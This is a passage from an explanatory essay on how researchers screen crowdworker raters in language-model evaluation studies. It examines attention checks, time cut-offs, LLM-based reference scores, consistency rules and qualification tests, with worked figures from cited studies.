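Adding checks also excludes more of the careful raters if failing one check is enough to exclude someone. If a careful rater misses any given instruction 5% of the time, two checks exclude about 10% of careful raters and four exclude about 19%. Offering more answer options per check avoids this problem, but a study of pairwise choices has only two buttons unless the researchers change the page for the check, which would make the check easier to spot. Häussler and Juzek warn that experienced workers already recognise instructions of this kind.

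People who always click the same side are another problem. If both items require the left button, someone who always clicks left passes and someone who always clicks right fails. Requiring the left button once and the right button once catches both. Always clicking left skews the averages little, because each abstract appeared on the left or right at random in the first round, but it dilutes the result just as random clicking does.

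### What a small preference owes to the filter

The people who remained chose the buzzword version in 52.4% of their 4,039 ratings and the other version in 47.6%, a lead of about 195 choices, or less than one per person. A chi-square test, which compares the counts with an even split, gave a value of 9.4. A value that high would occur about 0.2% of the time if raters had no preference and every rating were independent.

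The ratings were not independent, though, because each person gave about 19 of them and each pair received about 135. Juzek and Ward therefore also fitted a mixed-effects model, which allows for differences between people and between pairs. It again estimated 52.4%, with a z-value of 33.2, which they describe as significant. But a z-value that large measures the distance from 0%, and the relevant comparison is with 50%. Dividing 52.4 by 33.2 gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 13% of the time. The ratings favour the buzzword versions of these 30 pairs, but they are weak evidence that people would prefer such words in other abstracts.

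The published results cover only the filtered ratings, so we have to estimate the filter's effect. If the 176 people removed by the attention checks and the speed rule had stayed and clicked at random, the preference would have been about 51.3% and the chi-square value would have fallen to about 5. That is still above the usual significance threshold of 3.8, but chance variation in their clicks would have pushed it below 3.8 about one time in three.

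The filter also missed some random clickers, whose answers pulled the measured preference toward 50%. If they made up 16% of the remaining raters, the attentive raters preferred the buzzword version 52.9% of the time. Better checks would have made little difference to the size of the effect, although they might have made it easier to detect.

These estimates assume that the excluded people had no preference. If they had chosen the other version 52.9% of the time, the lead would have disappeared. If they had chosen the buzzword version 55% of the time, the overall preference would have risen to 53.6%. When a panel loses nearly half its members, a small overall effect therefore depends heavily on what those members chose. Publishing the unfiltered percentage next to the filtered one would show how much excluding them changed the result.

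Some of the people who stayed were clearly reading. In pairs where the buzzword version contained "nuanced", only 46.6% preferred that version, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Random clicking would give about 50% in both sets of pairs. The researchers noticed the pattern only afterwards, so it needs a new test. In the first round, however, participants had similarly tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they had learned to associate the word with AI.

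Other evidence also supports the wider hypothesis. Of 32 words that earlier research had identified as overused by language models, 28 were among the words that Llama used more after training on human preferences. *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (Juzek, Ming and Hernandez, 2026) has since introduced measures of overuse that do not depend on hand-picked words.

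### Second-language readers and skimmers

Many people in the 29 countries read English as a second language. A minimum time never removes them for reading slowly, but it lets slow readers skip more of the text. Someone who reads at 150 words a minute needs 84 seconds for both abstracts, and someone who reads at 320 needs 39. With a cut-off of 14.1 seconds for the two abstracts together, the slow reader can pass after reading a sixth of the text, while the fast reader has to read more than a third.

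A stricter formula would not solve this, because it would remove quick, careful readers before it caught slow readers who skim. Researchers could instead time each rater on a few practice texts, ask questions about the content, and then set a cut-off for that rater. Careless raters might deliberately read at different speeds in the practice and the main task, but the questions would at least show whether they had understood the practice texts.

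The instructed-response items are more likely to be unfair to second-language readers. In the first round, the instruction was in the middle of the text, so an honest rater who struggles with biomedical English may miss it by skipping a difficult passage. An honest fluent reader may also miss it by comparing only the opening sentences.

It isn't obvious that this study should remove such people. Juzek and Ward wanted to imitate the workers who rate answers for AI companies, and suggest that those workers may skim unfamiliar text and treat certain words as a sign of quality. If so, the skimmers are the most likely to prefer the buzzword version, and the attention checks may have removed many of them. Their ratings would be noise in a study of which abstract is better, but they may be the most useful ratings in the panel for studying how hurried workers shape a language model.

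The choices of the 176 excluded people could help separate random clickers from skimmers. Random clickers should split evenly between the versions, whereas skimmers who judge by vocabulary should choose the buzzword version more often than the people who passed did.

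## Screening by the ratings themselves: empathy in replies about trauma

Researchers can also screen raters by the scores they give, either by comparing those scores with reference scores or by looking for contradictions in one person's answers. BN, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) used reference scores from a language model in *The Pursuit of Empathy*, a study of whether small language models can reply with empathy to people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

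The team tested eight models small enough to run on a person's own device. Each model answered six messages, one of them about a panic attack at a grocery store, before and after fine-tuning (extra training) on example dialogues. Claude Sonnet 3.5, a much larger model, had written the replies in those dialogues and also answered the six messages for comparison. The raters were Prolific participants who lived in the US and spoke English as a first language. They scored replies from 1 (not at all empathetic) to 5 (extremely empathetic).

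The survey had 24 questions, each showing one message and five replies. Two small models supplied two replies each, and Claude supplied the fifth. A rater who finished therefore gave 120 scores.

### From 151 surveys to 116 raters

Ten people tried a first version that asked them to rank the replies to each question. They took a median of about 26 minutes, found it tiring to keep their rankings consistent, and broke ties in contradictory ways. The researchers switched to separate scores from 1 to 5, and the median in a second trial fell to 23 minutes. (Their description of the final survey still lists a ranking task, so the change may not have been complete.)

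They then collected 151 surveys, which took between 4 and 78 minutes, and kept those completed in 10 to 75 minutes. A ten-minute survey allows 25 seconds per question. The five replies to the first question come to about 150 words, which an average reader takes about 34 seconds to read, so the lower limit was lenient.

The paper reports 142 surveys inside the time window but 146 after the next step, which is impossible if the team applied the rules one after another. The later totals make sense only if they start from all 151:

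| Reason for removal | Raters removed | Raters left |
|---|---|---|
| Failed an attention check | 5 | 146 |
| Left the survey early | 13 | 133 |
| Finished too quickly | 9 | 124 |
| Little variation and far from the reference scores | 8 | 116 |

The nine raters described as finishing "too quickly" are probably the same nine who fell outside the time window. If they were nine other people, only 115 raters would have remained before the last filter, fewer than the final 116. The description can't fit all nine, though, because the one who took 78 minutes was too slow. The paper doesn't report how many raters the last filter removed, but the totals imply eight.

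### How the last filter works

The language model Llama 4 Maverick scored the replies for warmth, genuineness and how well they suited the situation. The researchers ran it three times and averaged the results to get a reference score for each item. They then calculated two numbers for each rater. One was the standard deviation of the rater's own scores. The other was the mean absolute error, the average distance between the rater's scores (s) and the reference scores (g), ignoring direction:

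mean absolute error = (|s₁ − g₁| + |s₂ − g₂| + … + |s₂₄ − g₂₄|) / 24

The filter removed a rater only if the standard deviation was below 0.6 and the error was above 0.9. The researchers chose both cut-offs after seeing how the two numbers varied across the panel, so the exclusion was post hoc.

Suppose there are only six replies, with reference scores of 5, 4, 4, 4, 3 and 4:

| Rater | Scores | Standard deviation | Mean error | Result |
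|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-liner who picks 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 2.00 | Removed |
| Straight-liner who picks 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 0.33 | Stays |
| Random clicker | 1, 5, 2, 4, 3, 5 | 1.49 | 1.33 | Stays |
| Careful dissenter with strong likes and dislikes | 2, 4, 1, 5, 3, 2 | 1.34 | 1.50 | Stays |
| Careful dissenter who finds every reply formulaic | 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 2 | 0.47 | 1.67 | Removed |

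The filter catches a straight-liner only if the chosen number is far from the reference scores. It also can't distinguish a straight-liner who gives every reply the same low score from a dissenter who read every reply and liked none of them. The dissenter's opinion is plausible, since BN and colleagues criticise the small models' replies as generic and found the suggestion to join a support group more than ten times.

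The 116 raters who stayed had a mean error of 1.179, well above the limit of 0.9. The error condition alone would have removed many of them. They stayed because their scores varied enough, so the variance condition keeps anyone who disagrees with the model but uses more of the scale.

An error of 1.179 is also almost as large as random clicking would produce. Someone who picks scores from 1 to 5 with equal probability has an expected error of 1.2 if every reference score is 3, and more if the reference scores are higher or lower. The retained raters could still have been careful, because a rater who puts the replies in the same order as the model but scores each one a point lower has an error of 1.0. The measure doesn't separate harshness from carelessness, which a correlation with the reference scores would have done.

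The formula also uses 24 scores per rater, although each rater gave 120, and the paper doesn't explain how the 120 became 24. If the 24 scores were averages for each question, they would vary much less than the original ratings. The average of five unrelated scores, each with a standard deviation of 1.0, has a standard deviation of only 0.45, so a careful rater could easily fall below 0.6.

### When the reference is a language model

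When a rater's scores vary little, the filter keeps or removes that rater depending on whether the scores agree with Llama's. Suppose two people rate every reply, one giving scores around 4 and the other around 2. If Llama's scores are near 4, the filter keeps the first person and removes the second. The remaining panel then agrees with Llama slightly more than the original panel did. If someone later uses these ratings to show that Llama judges empathy as people do, the agreement they find will be partly due to the filter.

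The circularity mainly matters for people who reuse the data to test a language model judge. BN and colleagues instead compared the ratings with automatic measures of how closely each reply resembled Claude's, and found that those measures were poor indicators of perceived empathy. However, two of the eight small models were also Llama models, so a bias in the judge towards that family's style could have affected which raters stayed.

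Removing eight of the 124 raters probably had little effect. If the eight gave an average score of 2 and everyone else gave 3.6, removing them would raise the panel's average from 3.5 to 3.6. Comparisons between models would change even less, because the same people rated all of them. The original version of a model had a higher average score than the fine-tuned one in 26 of 48 comparisons and a lower one in 22. A rater who gives everything a 2 can't change which version scores higher. A harsh rater with slight preferences could reverse a close result, but that rater may well have read the replies.

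*Auto-Features* (Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues, 2026) also measured agreement before and after this kind of screening. People matched phrases in car advertisements to entries in each car's official list of features, and a language model did the same task. The preregistered rule would flag raters only if they agreed poorly with both the model and other people. It flagged nobody, because few items had two human raters. The team then removed two of the 44 rater accounts based only on their disagreement with the model, and replaced their 30 answers with the model's.

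Agreement between people and the model rose from 0.687 to 0.693 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement much as Krippendorff's alpha does. Some rise was almost certain, because the team had removed the people who agreed least with the model. Agreement among the people themselves did not change.

Checking the 30 answers by hand gave the researchers better evidence. One answer matched the word "Alarm" to a power socket and a leather steering wheel, which is wrong regardless of the model's output. A low empathy score can't be checked in the same way.

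### What the researchers could reply

BN and colleagues could point out that disagreement alone removed nobody, and that language models can be good judges of empathy. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had experts, crowdworkers and models score 200 conversations. On a version of kappa that penalises larger gaps more heavily, median agreement was 0.58 among the experts and 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts. The crowdworkers agreed with the experts less. If a model is closer to expert opinion than the average crowdworker is, a rater whose scores are far from the model's is somewhat more likely to be careless.

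But Kumar and colleagues did not test Llama 4 Maverick, and Gemini's agreement with the experts ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 depending on the question. The experts agreed with one another least on a set of questions that included a broad one about whether a reply showed understanding of the person's feelings, which is close to what BN and colleagues asked. Llama's three runs agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.88, but they could share the same errors because they came from one model.

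Even a reference that perfectly matched expert opinion might be the wrong one, because the study was about how empathetic ordinary people find the replies. BN and colleagues report that ratings varied widely between individuals and treat this as a sign that empathy is subjective. Some disagreement with the reference is therefore part of what they set out to measure.

Disagreement is also weaker evidence of inattention on difficult items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that crowdworkers' answers were more divided on the ten texts where language models agreed least than on the ten where the models agreed most. A filter that used only items on which several different models agreed would be less likely to exclude raters for reasonable disagreement, although it would still favour people who agree with models.

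The simplest safeguard is to keep the thing being tested out of the exclusion rule. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) tested two automatic measures against human judgments. A separate team could exclude people only for reasons that involved neither measure, such as failed attention checks. It removed one person, and putting that person's 14 reviews back changed the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%. BN and colleagues could likewise have reported their results for all 124 raters.

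### Checking raters against themselves

A filter that compares a rater's answers with one another needs no reference. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes showing people some items twice and checking whether they answer the same way. This works especially well for close choices. If experts are evenly split between two texts, a careful rater will match a given expert only half the time, no more often than someone clicking at random. But the careful rater will probably make the same choice when shown the pair again.

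The empathy survey already contained repeated items, because Claude's reply to each message appeared in four different questions. A random clicker would give the same reply four identical scores less than 1% of the time. The other replies on the page were different each time, so even careful raters might change their scores a little, and a sensible rule would allow small differences. Straight-liners would pass, so this check works best alongside one for low variation.

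Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, looked for a different kind of contradiction. Raters saw several examples from two systems, X and Y, and estimated the chance that X was better. As a check, they also estimated the chance that Y was better. The two answers should add up to about 100%, and the researchers' rule was to remove anyone whose total exceeded 110% even once.

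| Chance that X is better | Chance that Y is better | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 100% | Stays |
| 70% | 45% | 115% | Removed |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | Stays |
| 30% | 30% | 60% | Stays |

The rule checks for contradictions in only one direction, so it keeps the last rater, whose contradiction is larger than the second rater's. It would also keep someone who reads nothing and always answers 50%.

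Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tried the rule on images rather than text. DALL-E, an early image generator, made one set of pictures from normal descriptions and another from the same descriptions with the words scrambled. The normal descriptions should have produced better pictures, so the researchers had an expected result to test against. Of the 60 people they recruited on Mechanical Turk, 29 remained after they applied this rule and excluded non-native English speakers and people who took part more than once.

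Raters preferred the pictures from normal descriptions even before the filtering, and the effect grew afterwards. The two answers also became more consistent with each other, but partly because the rule removes people whose answers add up to too much. The growth in the effect is more informative, because removing high totals doesn't by itself make the remaining people more certain.

The filter wasn't essential to the method, however. In the main experiment, 90 people judged stories by four versions of GPT-3 and by human writers, and the probability questions produced all five expected results without the filter.

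### Attention or skill with probability?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky introduce the rule as a way to remove people with "a poor understanding of probability", but they also discuss it as a remedy for raters who don't read. We can't tell from the number of people removed which kind of rater the rule mostly catches. If someone picks two percentages at random, the two will add up to more than 110% about 40% of the time. In the image experiment, where each person answered four such pairs of questions, the rule would catch about 87% of random clickers.

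But it could also exclude many careful people. If careful raters' totals average 100% with a standard deviation of 10 points, about half of them will exceed 110% at least once in four attempts. Losing 31 of 60 people could therefore mean that most of the panel was careless, or that most were careful but made rough estimates.

Other research shows that contradictions of this kind are common. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, discuss an earlier study in which 1,451 Americans estimated Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's chances of winning individual states in 2020. Their estimates for the two candidates often didn't add up, even though the questions appeared in the same part of the survey. GPT-5 made almost no such errors on the same task, so a consistent total doesn't even show that a person answered.

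*Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* notes that most studies of such paired estimates have found totals below 100%, an error the 110% rule never catches.

Skill with numbers may explain only part of the problem. In *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, Winman, Juslin and colleagues (2014) tested 213 Swedish adults for a related error, judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. People who were better with numbers made this error slightly less often, but it was common at every level of skill.

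Researchers could learn more by adding a plainly bad text as a control item. A rater who recognises that it is bad and takes a normal amount of time, but still contradicts themselves, probably struggles with percentages. Their preference between the two systems may still be sound, and asking them to choose between X and Y would record it.

Removing such people could also change whose preferences the study measures. In the empathy study, raters with graduate degrees gave two of the small models significantly lower scores than other raters. A filter that favours people who are good with numbers might keep more of these raters, and the two models would then score lower even if everyone had read every reply.

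## When most raters fail the check: judging summaries

A control item is useful only if attentive raters get it right. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, included two control items in a study of machine-written hotel summaries, and only a third of the raters passed both. It is hard to tell how many of the rest were careless.

### Marking errors in hotel summaries

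Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, wrote the summaries, which were short promotional lines based on hotel descriptions. Raters compared each summary with its description and marked any phrase that contained an error. They also had to label each error as incorrect (contradicting the description), misleading (taking a fact out of context, such as turning a pool table into a swimming pool) or non-checkable (absent from the description).

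The researchers ran three pilot studies to test the instructions, the effort and the time needed. They then recruited 124 native English speakers from the UK and the US through Prolific, all with approval rates above 90%. They put longer and shorter descriptions in separate rounds to make the time estimates accurate. Each rater judged eight summaries and two control items, and earned a bonus for passing both controls. Including the pilots, the study cost almost £800.

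One control item was a summary that described a hotel in Dubai as having views across the Hudson River. The other was a summary the researchers had carefully checked and found free of errors.

| Result | Share of raters |
|---|---|
| Marked an error in the Dubai summary | 76% |
| Labelled that error "incorrect", as intended | 39% |
| Left the error-free summary unmarked | 51% |
| Passed both checks | 33% |

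The July 2025 preprint reported that 24% of raters passed a check that was meant to be simple and visible. The published version corrects the figure to 33%, and its breakdown shows that three quarters of the raters noticed something wrong with the Dubai summary. They did worse on the error-free summary, where 49% marked an error.

In the real task, raters also marked errors that weren't there. Experts at trivago, the hotel search company where Mahamood works, examined 60 of the marked errors and found that 32 were not errors. The raters had marked errors in 42% of the summaries. The true share may be much lower, although the raters probably missed some errors too.

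The researchers kept the ratings of people who failed the checks. They had little choice, because each of the 496 summaries had only two raters. Removing two thirds of the raters at random would have left about 45% of the summaries with no rating and only 11% with both.

### Careless raters, a hard check or low pay?

A rater in a hurry would probably mark nothing, since marking and labelling a phrase takes extra clicks. The 24% who marked nothing in the Dubai summary are therefore the most likely to have been careless. Some careless raters may also have marked phrases at random, which would make the share of careless raters higher.

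Haste is a weaker explanation for the false alarms. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that raters who could not quickly find a fact in a long description marked it as an error, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the browser's search function. These raters would have read the summary but given up on the description too soon. Raters may also have expected an error in every summary because they were asked to look for errors.

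The labels were also hard to apply. The description of a Dubai hotel never mentions a view of the Hudson River, so a rater could understandably label that claim "non-checkable". Under the instructions, "incorrect" was only for contradictions and severe errors, such as naming the wrong place. A rater who chose the wrong label had still noticed the problem, and it is unclear whether the researchers counted that answer as a pass.

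Pay was not unusually low. Everyone earned a base rate of £8 an hour, above Prolific's minimum of £6, and raters who passed both checks earned another £4.60. But if the base pay and bonus were fixed sums based on the expected time, raters could still earn more per hour by rushing. Someone who finished in half the expected time would have made £16 an hour without the bonus, while a careful rater who took the full time would have made £12.60 with it.

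*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) describes a much steeper bonus. Workers earned $0.15 per task and another $0.85 if they passed all the checks. Someone who failed would have had to work nearly seven times as fast to earn as much as someone who passed.

An earlier set of ratings in the hotel study also points to the difficulty of the task. About 30 people judged each of 120 summaries, but they only had to choose among four answers: no error, an unsupported claim, a contradiction, or both kinds of error. Each person had one check, a summary with a very prominent error. After the researchers removed everyone who failed it, 19 to 22 judgments per summary (63% to 73%) remained. That is close to the 76% who noticed the error in the Dubai summary, so the two panels may have been about equally attentive. If so, the pass rate in the later study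 was lower mostly because the checks were harder.

### When attentive raters do no better than chance

Poor performance can also mean that the task is nearly impossible for the raters. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark, August and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers whether stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or a language model. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the workers were right 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2 but only 49.9% when it was GPT-3.

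Although 49.9% looks like random clicking, the difference between that score and the one for GPT-2 probably came from the texts. Workers who judged GPT-2 had the same rules and pay, so carelessness should have been about as common among them. The researchers also asked for a written comment on every text, and across their experiments they rejected 18.6% of participants, mainly for comments that were copied, vague or inconsistent with the rating.

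The comments suggest that workers relied too heavily on form, such as spelling, grammar and style. In a sample of 150 comments, they mentioned form nearly twice as often as content, but GPT-3 wrote fluently enough that form was little help in identifying its text. When other workers first practised on three texts and saw the correct answers, their comments mentioned content twice as often, but their accuracy rose only to 55%, little better than chance.

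The preprint of the hotel study concluded that tasks with long texts and potentially subjective judgments are unsuitable for crowdworkers. The published version is more cautious and suggests that difficult tasks have more people rate fewer texts, or use only trusted workers who have passed several qualification tests. Its advice fits the evidence better, because the study did not test the effects of length, subjectivity and pay separately.

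For their main analysis, Schmidtová and colleagues used the simpler four-answer ratings instead. They compared these with automatic measures, and a very basic one worked well, the share of a summary's words that also appeared in the description. The smaller this share, the more raters saw an error, with a correlation of 0.63. They recommend such measures when nothing better is available, though not as the only evidence. Word overlap can easily miss errors, since "pets are allowed" and "pets are not allowed" share nearly all their words.

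With the error marks from the later panel, the correlation was only 0.17. False alarms probably explain part of the difference. But that panel also had two raters per summary instead of about 20, and a different model wrote the summaries it judged.

### What makes a check work

*Content Planning for Neural Story Generation with Aristotelian Rescoring* (Goldfarb-Tarrant et al., 2020) tried two kinds of attention check on Mechanical Turk workers who compared machine-written stories. Asking whether a keyword was in the title did not work, but simple true-or-false statements, such as "The protagonist is a child", were very effective at filtering out poor responses. One likely reason is that a rater can spot a keyword at a glance but has to understand the title to judge the statement.

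About 15% of responses failed the check. The researchers excluded them and collected new ones until every comparison had its full set of judges, which avoids the gaps that exclusion would have left in the hotel study. They also reviewed every question that fewer than 80% of raters had answered correctly, to check that it was not too hard. Both control items in the hotel study fell below that threshold and would have needed the same review.

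The true-or-false questions were about the title, a short writing prompt, so a rater could answer correctly without reading either story. About half of all guesses would also pass, as with the two-button checks on scientific abstracts. The researchers told workers to answer "no" if the title did not settle the question, so the questions need to include enough true statements to catch people who always click "no".

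Judging a summary requires reading both the source and the summary, but a check may test only one of these. *HighRES* (2019) used a true-or-false question about the source article. *UniSumEval* (2024) used a random summary sentence as its control item, which raters should always have labelled factually wrong. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* used one sentence copied from the article and one garbled mixture of two article sentences. Workers had to judge both correctly, spend at least 30 seconds on the task, and explain each answer.

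| Check | Who can pass without doing the whole task |
|---|---|
| Whether a keyword is in the title | Someone who glances at the title |
| True-or-false question about the title | Someone who skips the stories |
| True-or-false question about the article | Someone who skips the summary |
| Random summary sentence | Someone who knows only the article's topic |
| One copied sentence and one garbled sentence | Someone who notices which sentence makes sense |
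| Error-free summary | Someone who never marks anything |

Combining checks with opposite answers closes some of these gaps. In the hotel study, a rater who marked nothing would fail on the Dubai summary, and one who marked every summary would fail on the error-free one. But to pass the error-free check, a rater had to verify every claim against the description, which is as hard as the real task. A rater who failed it had made unreliable marks but had not necessarily been careless.

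### Choosing raters before the study

Researchers can also test raters first and invite only the best to the main study. In *A Needle in a Haystack* (2022), Zhang, Mille and colleagues did this on Mechanical Turk to find raters for summaries. All 200 applicants lived in the US and had more than 1,000 approved tasks, with an approval rate of at least 99%.

The first step was a qualification test. After some training, workers read three documents with a summary of each and answered six yes-or-no questions per summary. The questions covered qualities such as grammar, faithfulness to the document and whether the summary captured the most important information. The researchers compared the answers with their own and allowed at most one mistake. The test also included an instructed-response item.

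The second step tested endurance. Workers spent about an hour scoring 40 summaries from 1 to 10 for how well they captured the important information. Anyone who finished joined the list of approved workers. In the third step, workers compared machine-written summaries with a reference summary and scored from 1 to 5 how much of the information in each also appeared in the other.

| Stage | Workers left |
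|---|---|
| Took the qualification test | 200 |
| Passed the instructed-response item | 138 |
| Made at most one mistake | 26 |
| Finished the endurance task | 12 |
| Took part in the final comparison task | 8 |

The approved workers agreed well with one another. On the endurance task their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.396, compared with 0.201 for three language researchers who did the same task. Zhang and colleagues also gave the final task to 276 new workers, so that they could compare selection beforehand with filtering afterwards:

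| Panel for the final task | Alpha |
|---|---|
| 8 approved workers | 0.534 |
| 276 new workers, no filter | 0.080 |
| 25 new workers who exceeded a minimum reading time and did at least three tasks | About the same as with no filter |
| New workers with high estimated reliability (19% of them) | 0.380 |

The reading-time filter removed more than 90% of the new workers and hardly changed agreement among the rest. The reliability filter used MACE, a statistical model that estimates each worker's competence from everyone's answers. This filter raised agreement considerably but left an average of only 2.4 workers per task, compared with 8 on the approved panel.

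Recruitment cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12 approved workers. That was low partly because the qualification test paid $1, or $2 an hour. At Prolific's minimum of $8 an hour, wages for the 200 tests would be $800 instead of $200. The expense is easier to justify if a team can reuse the raters in many studies.

### What a panel chosen for agreement loses

Most of the people who failed to qualify had passed the attention check. Of the 200 applicants, 112 passed it but differed from the researchers on more than one answer. Some probably misunderstood the task or read too quickly, but the test was also strict enough to exclude many careful people. If all 18 answers counted, a worker who matched the researchers on 90% of questions would have had only a 45% chance of qualifying. Of the 138 workers who passed the attention check, 19% qualified, which is the rate one would expect if each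 of them matched the researchers about 84% of the time.

That strictness is reasonable for grammar, where an answer is usually right or wrong, but harder to defend for the question of which information matters most, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the most subjective of the six. Workers who differed from the researchers on two such judgments could not join the panel, even if they had read carefully. The endurance task then selected partly for workers with free time, since 7 of the 26 who qualified never started it and another 7 did not finish.

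High agreement also did not mean that the approved workers were right. Zhang and colleagues compared a sample of 50 of the workers' final scores with expert judgments and found a correlation of only 0.03, though with a very wide margin of error. In one case, the reference summary was about how rarely chief executives speak to the press, and the machine's summary was "Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight." When asked how much of the machine's summary appeared in the reference, the approved workers gave a median score of 5, meaning all of it, while the experts gave 1.

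Workers from CloudResearch, a company that supplies vetted raters, also gave that summary a 5. Both groups may have misunderstood the question in the same way. Adding more raters would not correct such an error, because averaging removes only mistakes that differ from person to person.

The workers who passed the MACE filter agreed with one another fairly well, as did the approved workers, but the correlation between the two groups' scores was slightly negative (−0.08). At least one group must have been consistently rating something other than what the researchers had asked about. Clark and colleagues also found that higher agreement did not go with higher accuracy. For stories, workers given detailed instructions had an alpha of 0.11 and were right 50% of the time, while those who practised on examples had an alpha of 0.06 and were right 57% of the time.

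A qualification test can avoid some of this by using only questions with clear answers. For the hotel study, it could include a question about whether a Dubai hotel overlooks the Hudson River but leave out whether an attraction 10 kilometres away is "close", since attentive people can disagree about that. The pass mark should still allow for slips. *UniSumEval* required full marks on ten comprehension questions, and a careful worker who slips on 5% of such questions has only about a 60% chance of passing.

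## Tests on people known to be answering carelessly

In an ordinary study, a team can count the raters its filter removed, but it can't tell how many of them had read every text or how many careless raters stayed. Survey researchers have a way to count both kinds of error. They ask randomly chosen participants to fill in a questionnaire carelessly, so they know who was careless.

The tests measure a filter's sensitivity, which is the share of careless people it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of careful people it does not flag.

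### Asking people to be careless

*Careless responding detection revisited* (Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues, 2024) describes five experiments of this kind. In the first two, 698 Swiss conscripts watched a five-minute video of an actor playing a candidate for promotion and then rated the candidate's personality on 60 statements. One group answered honestly, another answered carelessly throughout, and a third answered carelessly only on the last 20 statements. The researchers asked both careless groups to finish as quickly as possible without getting caught.

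The third experiment failed because the instructions didn't work as intended. In the last two experiments, 962 Prolific workers described their own personalities twice. Everyone answered carefully the first time. The second time, the researchers asked some of them to make no effort, either throughout or in the last third, and promised there would be no penalty. This let the researchers compare each person's careless answers with their careful ones.

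### Which signals worked

Goldammer and colleagues scored each signal by how often it makes a randomly chosen careless person look more suspicious than a randomly chosen careful one. This measure, the AUC (area under the curve), is 1 for a perfect signal and 0.5 for one that is no better than chance.

| Signal | AUC, careless throughout | AUC, careless in the last third |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent answers to similar questions | 0.84 to 0.93 | 0.77 to 0.86 |
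| Average time per question | 0.85 to 0.92 | Chance to 0.69 |
| Longest run of identical answers | Chance to 0.70 | Chance to 0.59 |
| Low variation in answers | Chance to 0.66 | Chance or worse |
| Three absurd statements | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.62 to 0.66 |
| Eight absurd statements | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Eight instructed-response items | 0.84 | 0.75 |

Average time per question worked well for detecting people who rushed the whole questionnaire but poorly for those who rushed only the end, because an average can look normal despite a short burst of speed. Someone who spends 4 seconds on each of the first 40 questions and 1 second on each of the last 20 averages 3 seconds, the same as a careful person who is slightly quick.

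Time had performed better in earlier experiments. In one, completion time was the most reliable sign of careless answers, although none of the signals tested could detect people who deliberately faked their answers. Goldammer and colleagues suggest that times for individual questions might work better than their average. Bowling, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested a similar measure in three studies with 1,056 participants. It counts the questionnaire pages that a person answered in under two seconds per question, so slow answers at the start don't hide rushed ones at the end.

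The two measures of straight-lining were among the weakest signals. The instructions may partly explain this, since the conscripts were trying not to get caught and a row of identical answers is easy to spot. Denison and Wiernik had already objected, in *Comment on Goldammer et al. (2020)*, that an earlier experiment by Goldammer's group did not produce the full range of careless behaviour and so could not show whether such measures were useful. The longest run of identical answers worked slightly better on the Prolific workers, who had no reason to hide their carelessness, but it was still a poor signal.

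The wording of the questions also mattered. Straight-lining measures did no better than chance in the second experiment, where all the statements about a trait were worded in the same direction. A careful person who finds the candidate outgoing will agree with every statement about being outgoing. When half the statements are reversed, the same person has to switch between agreeing and disagreeing, so a straight-liner is a little easier to spot.

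Eight absurd statements, such as "I have never used a computer", were the best single signal. The number of statements may not fully explain the improvement over three, because the conscripts saw three and the Prolific workers saw eight. Even eight instructed-response items did worse than absurd statements, perhaps because some people pretending to be careless still noticed a direct instruction and followed it.

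### How many people each filter catches

Because AUC does not show how many mistakes a filter makes at a given cut-off, Goldammer and colleagues also calculated what share of careless people the direct checks caught when the cut-off wrongly flagged 5% of careful people. Among people who were careless throughout, three absurd statements caught 47%, eight absurd statements caught 95%, and eight instructed-response items caught 69%. Among people who were careless only in the last third, three absurd statements caught 12% to 35%, eight absurd statements caught 58%, and eight instructed-response items caught 54%.

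The study gives no such figure for time alone. In the three experiments that used it, a formula combining time with the two straight-lining measures caught 63% to 83% of the people who were careless throughout. A formula combining every useful signal caught all of them in both Prolific experiments. These perfect results probably overstate the formulas' accuracy, because a formula with a dozen signals can fit the quirks of the 120 or so people used to build it, and the researchers do not report testing the formulas on new people.

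In *Detecting Careless Responding in Survey Data Using Stochastic Gradient Boosting*, Schroeders, Schmidt and Gnambs (2021) asked 361 people to answer a 60-question personality questionnaire carefully and 244 to rush through it without reading closely. They trained a machine-learning model on part of the sample and tested it on the rest, where they set the share of careless people at 10%.

Using only the time spent on each page of ten questions, the model flagged 56% of the careless people and 29% of the careful ones. Adding their answers raised the share of careless people flagged to 60% and left the share of careful people flagged at 29%. Because careful people were nine times as common, 81% of the people flagged by the version with both inputs were careful. A simpler rule, flagging anyone with six identical answers in a row, caught 18% of the careless people and 10% of the careful ones.

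The same researchers also tested the methods on computer-generated careless answers, with much better results. One measure of how much a person's answers vary caught 68% to 80% of the simulated careless respondents but only 14% of the real ones. People who hurry are less predictable than simulated respondents, which follow a rule such as repeating 1-2-3.

Response time probably did so much better in Goldammer's experiments partly because the Prolific workers had just answered the same questions, so they might have been faster the second time even if they had been careful. The researchers acknowledge that the accuracy of response time may depend on this comparison. In the other study, some people in the careful group may have hurried and some in the careless group may have read the questions out of curiosity, which would make the filters look worse than they are.

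### A panel of 20

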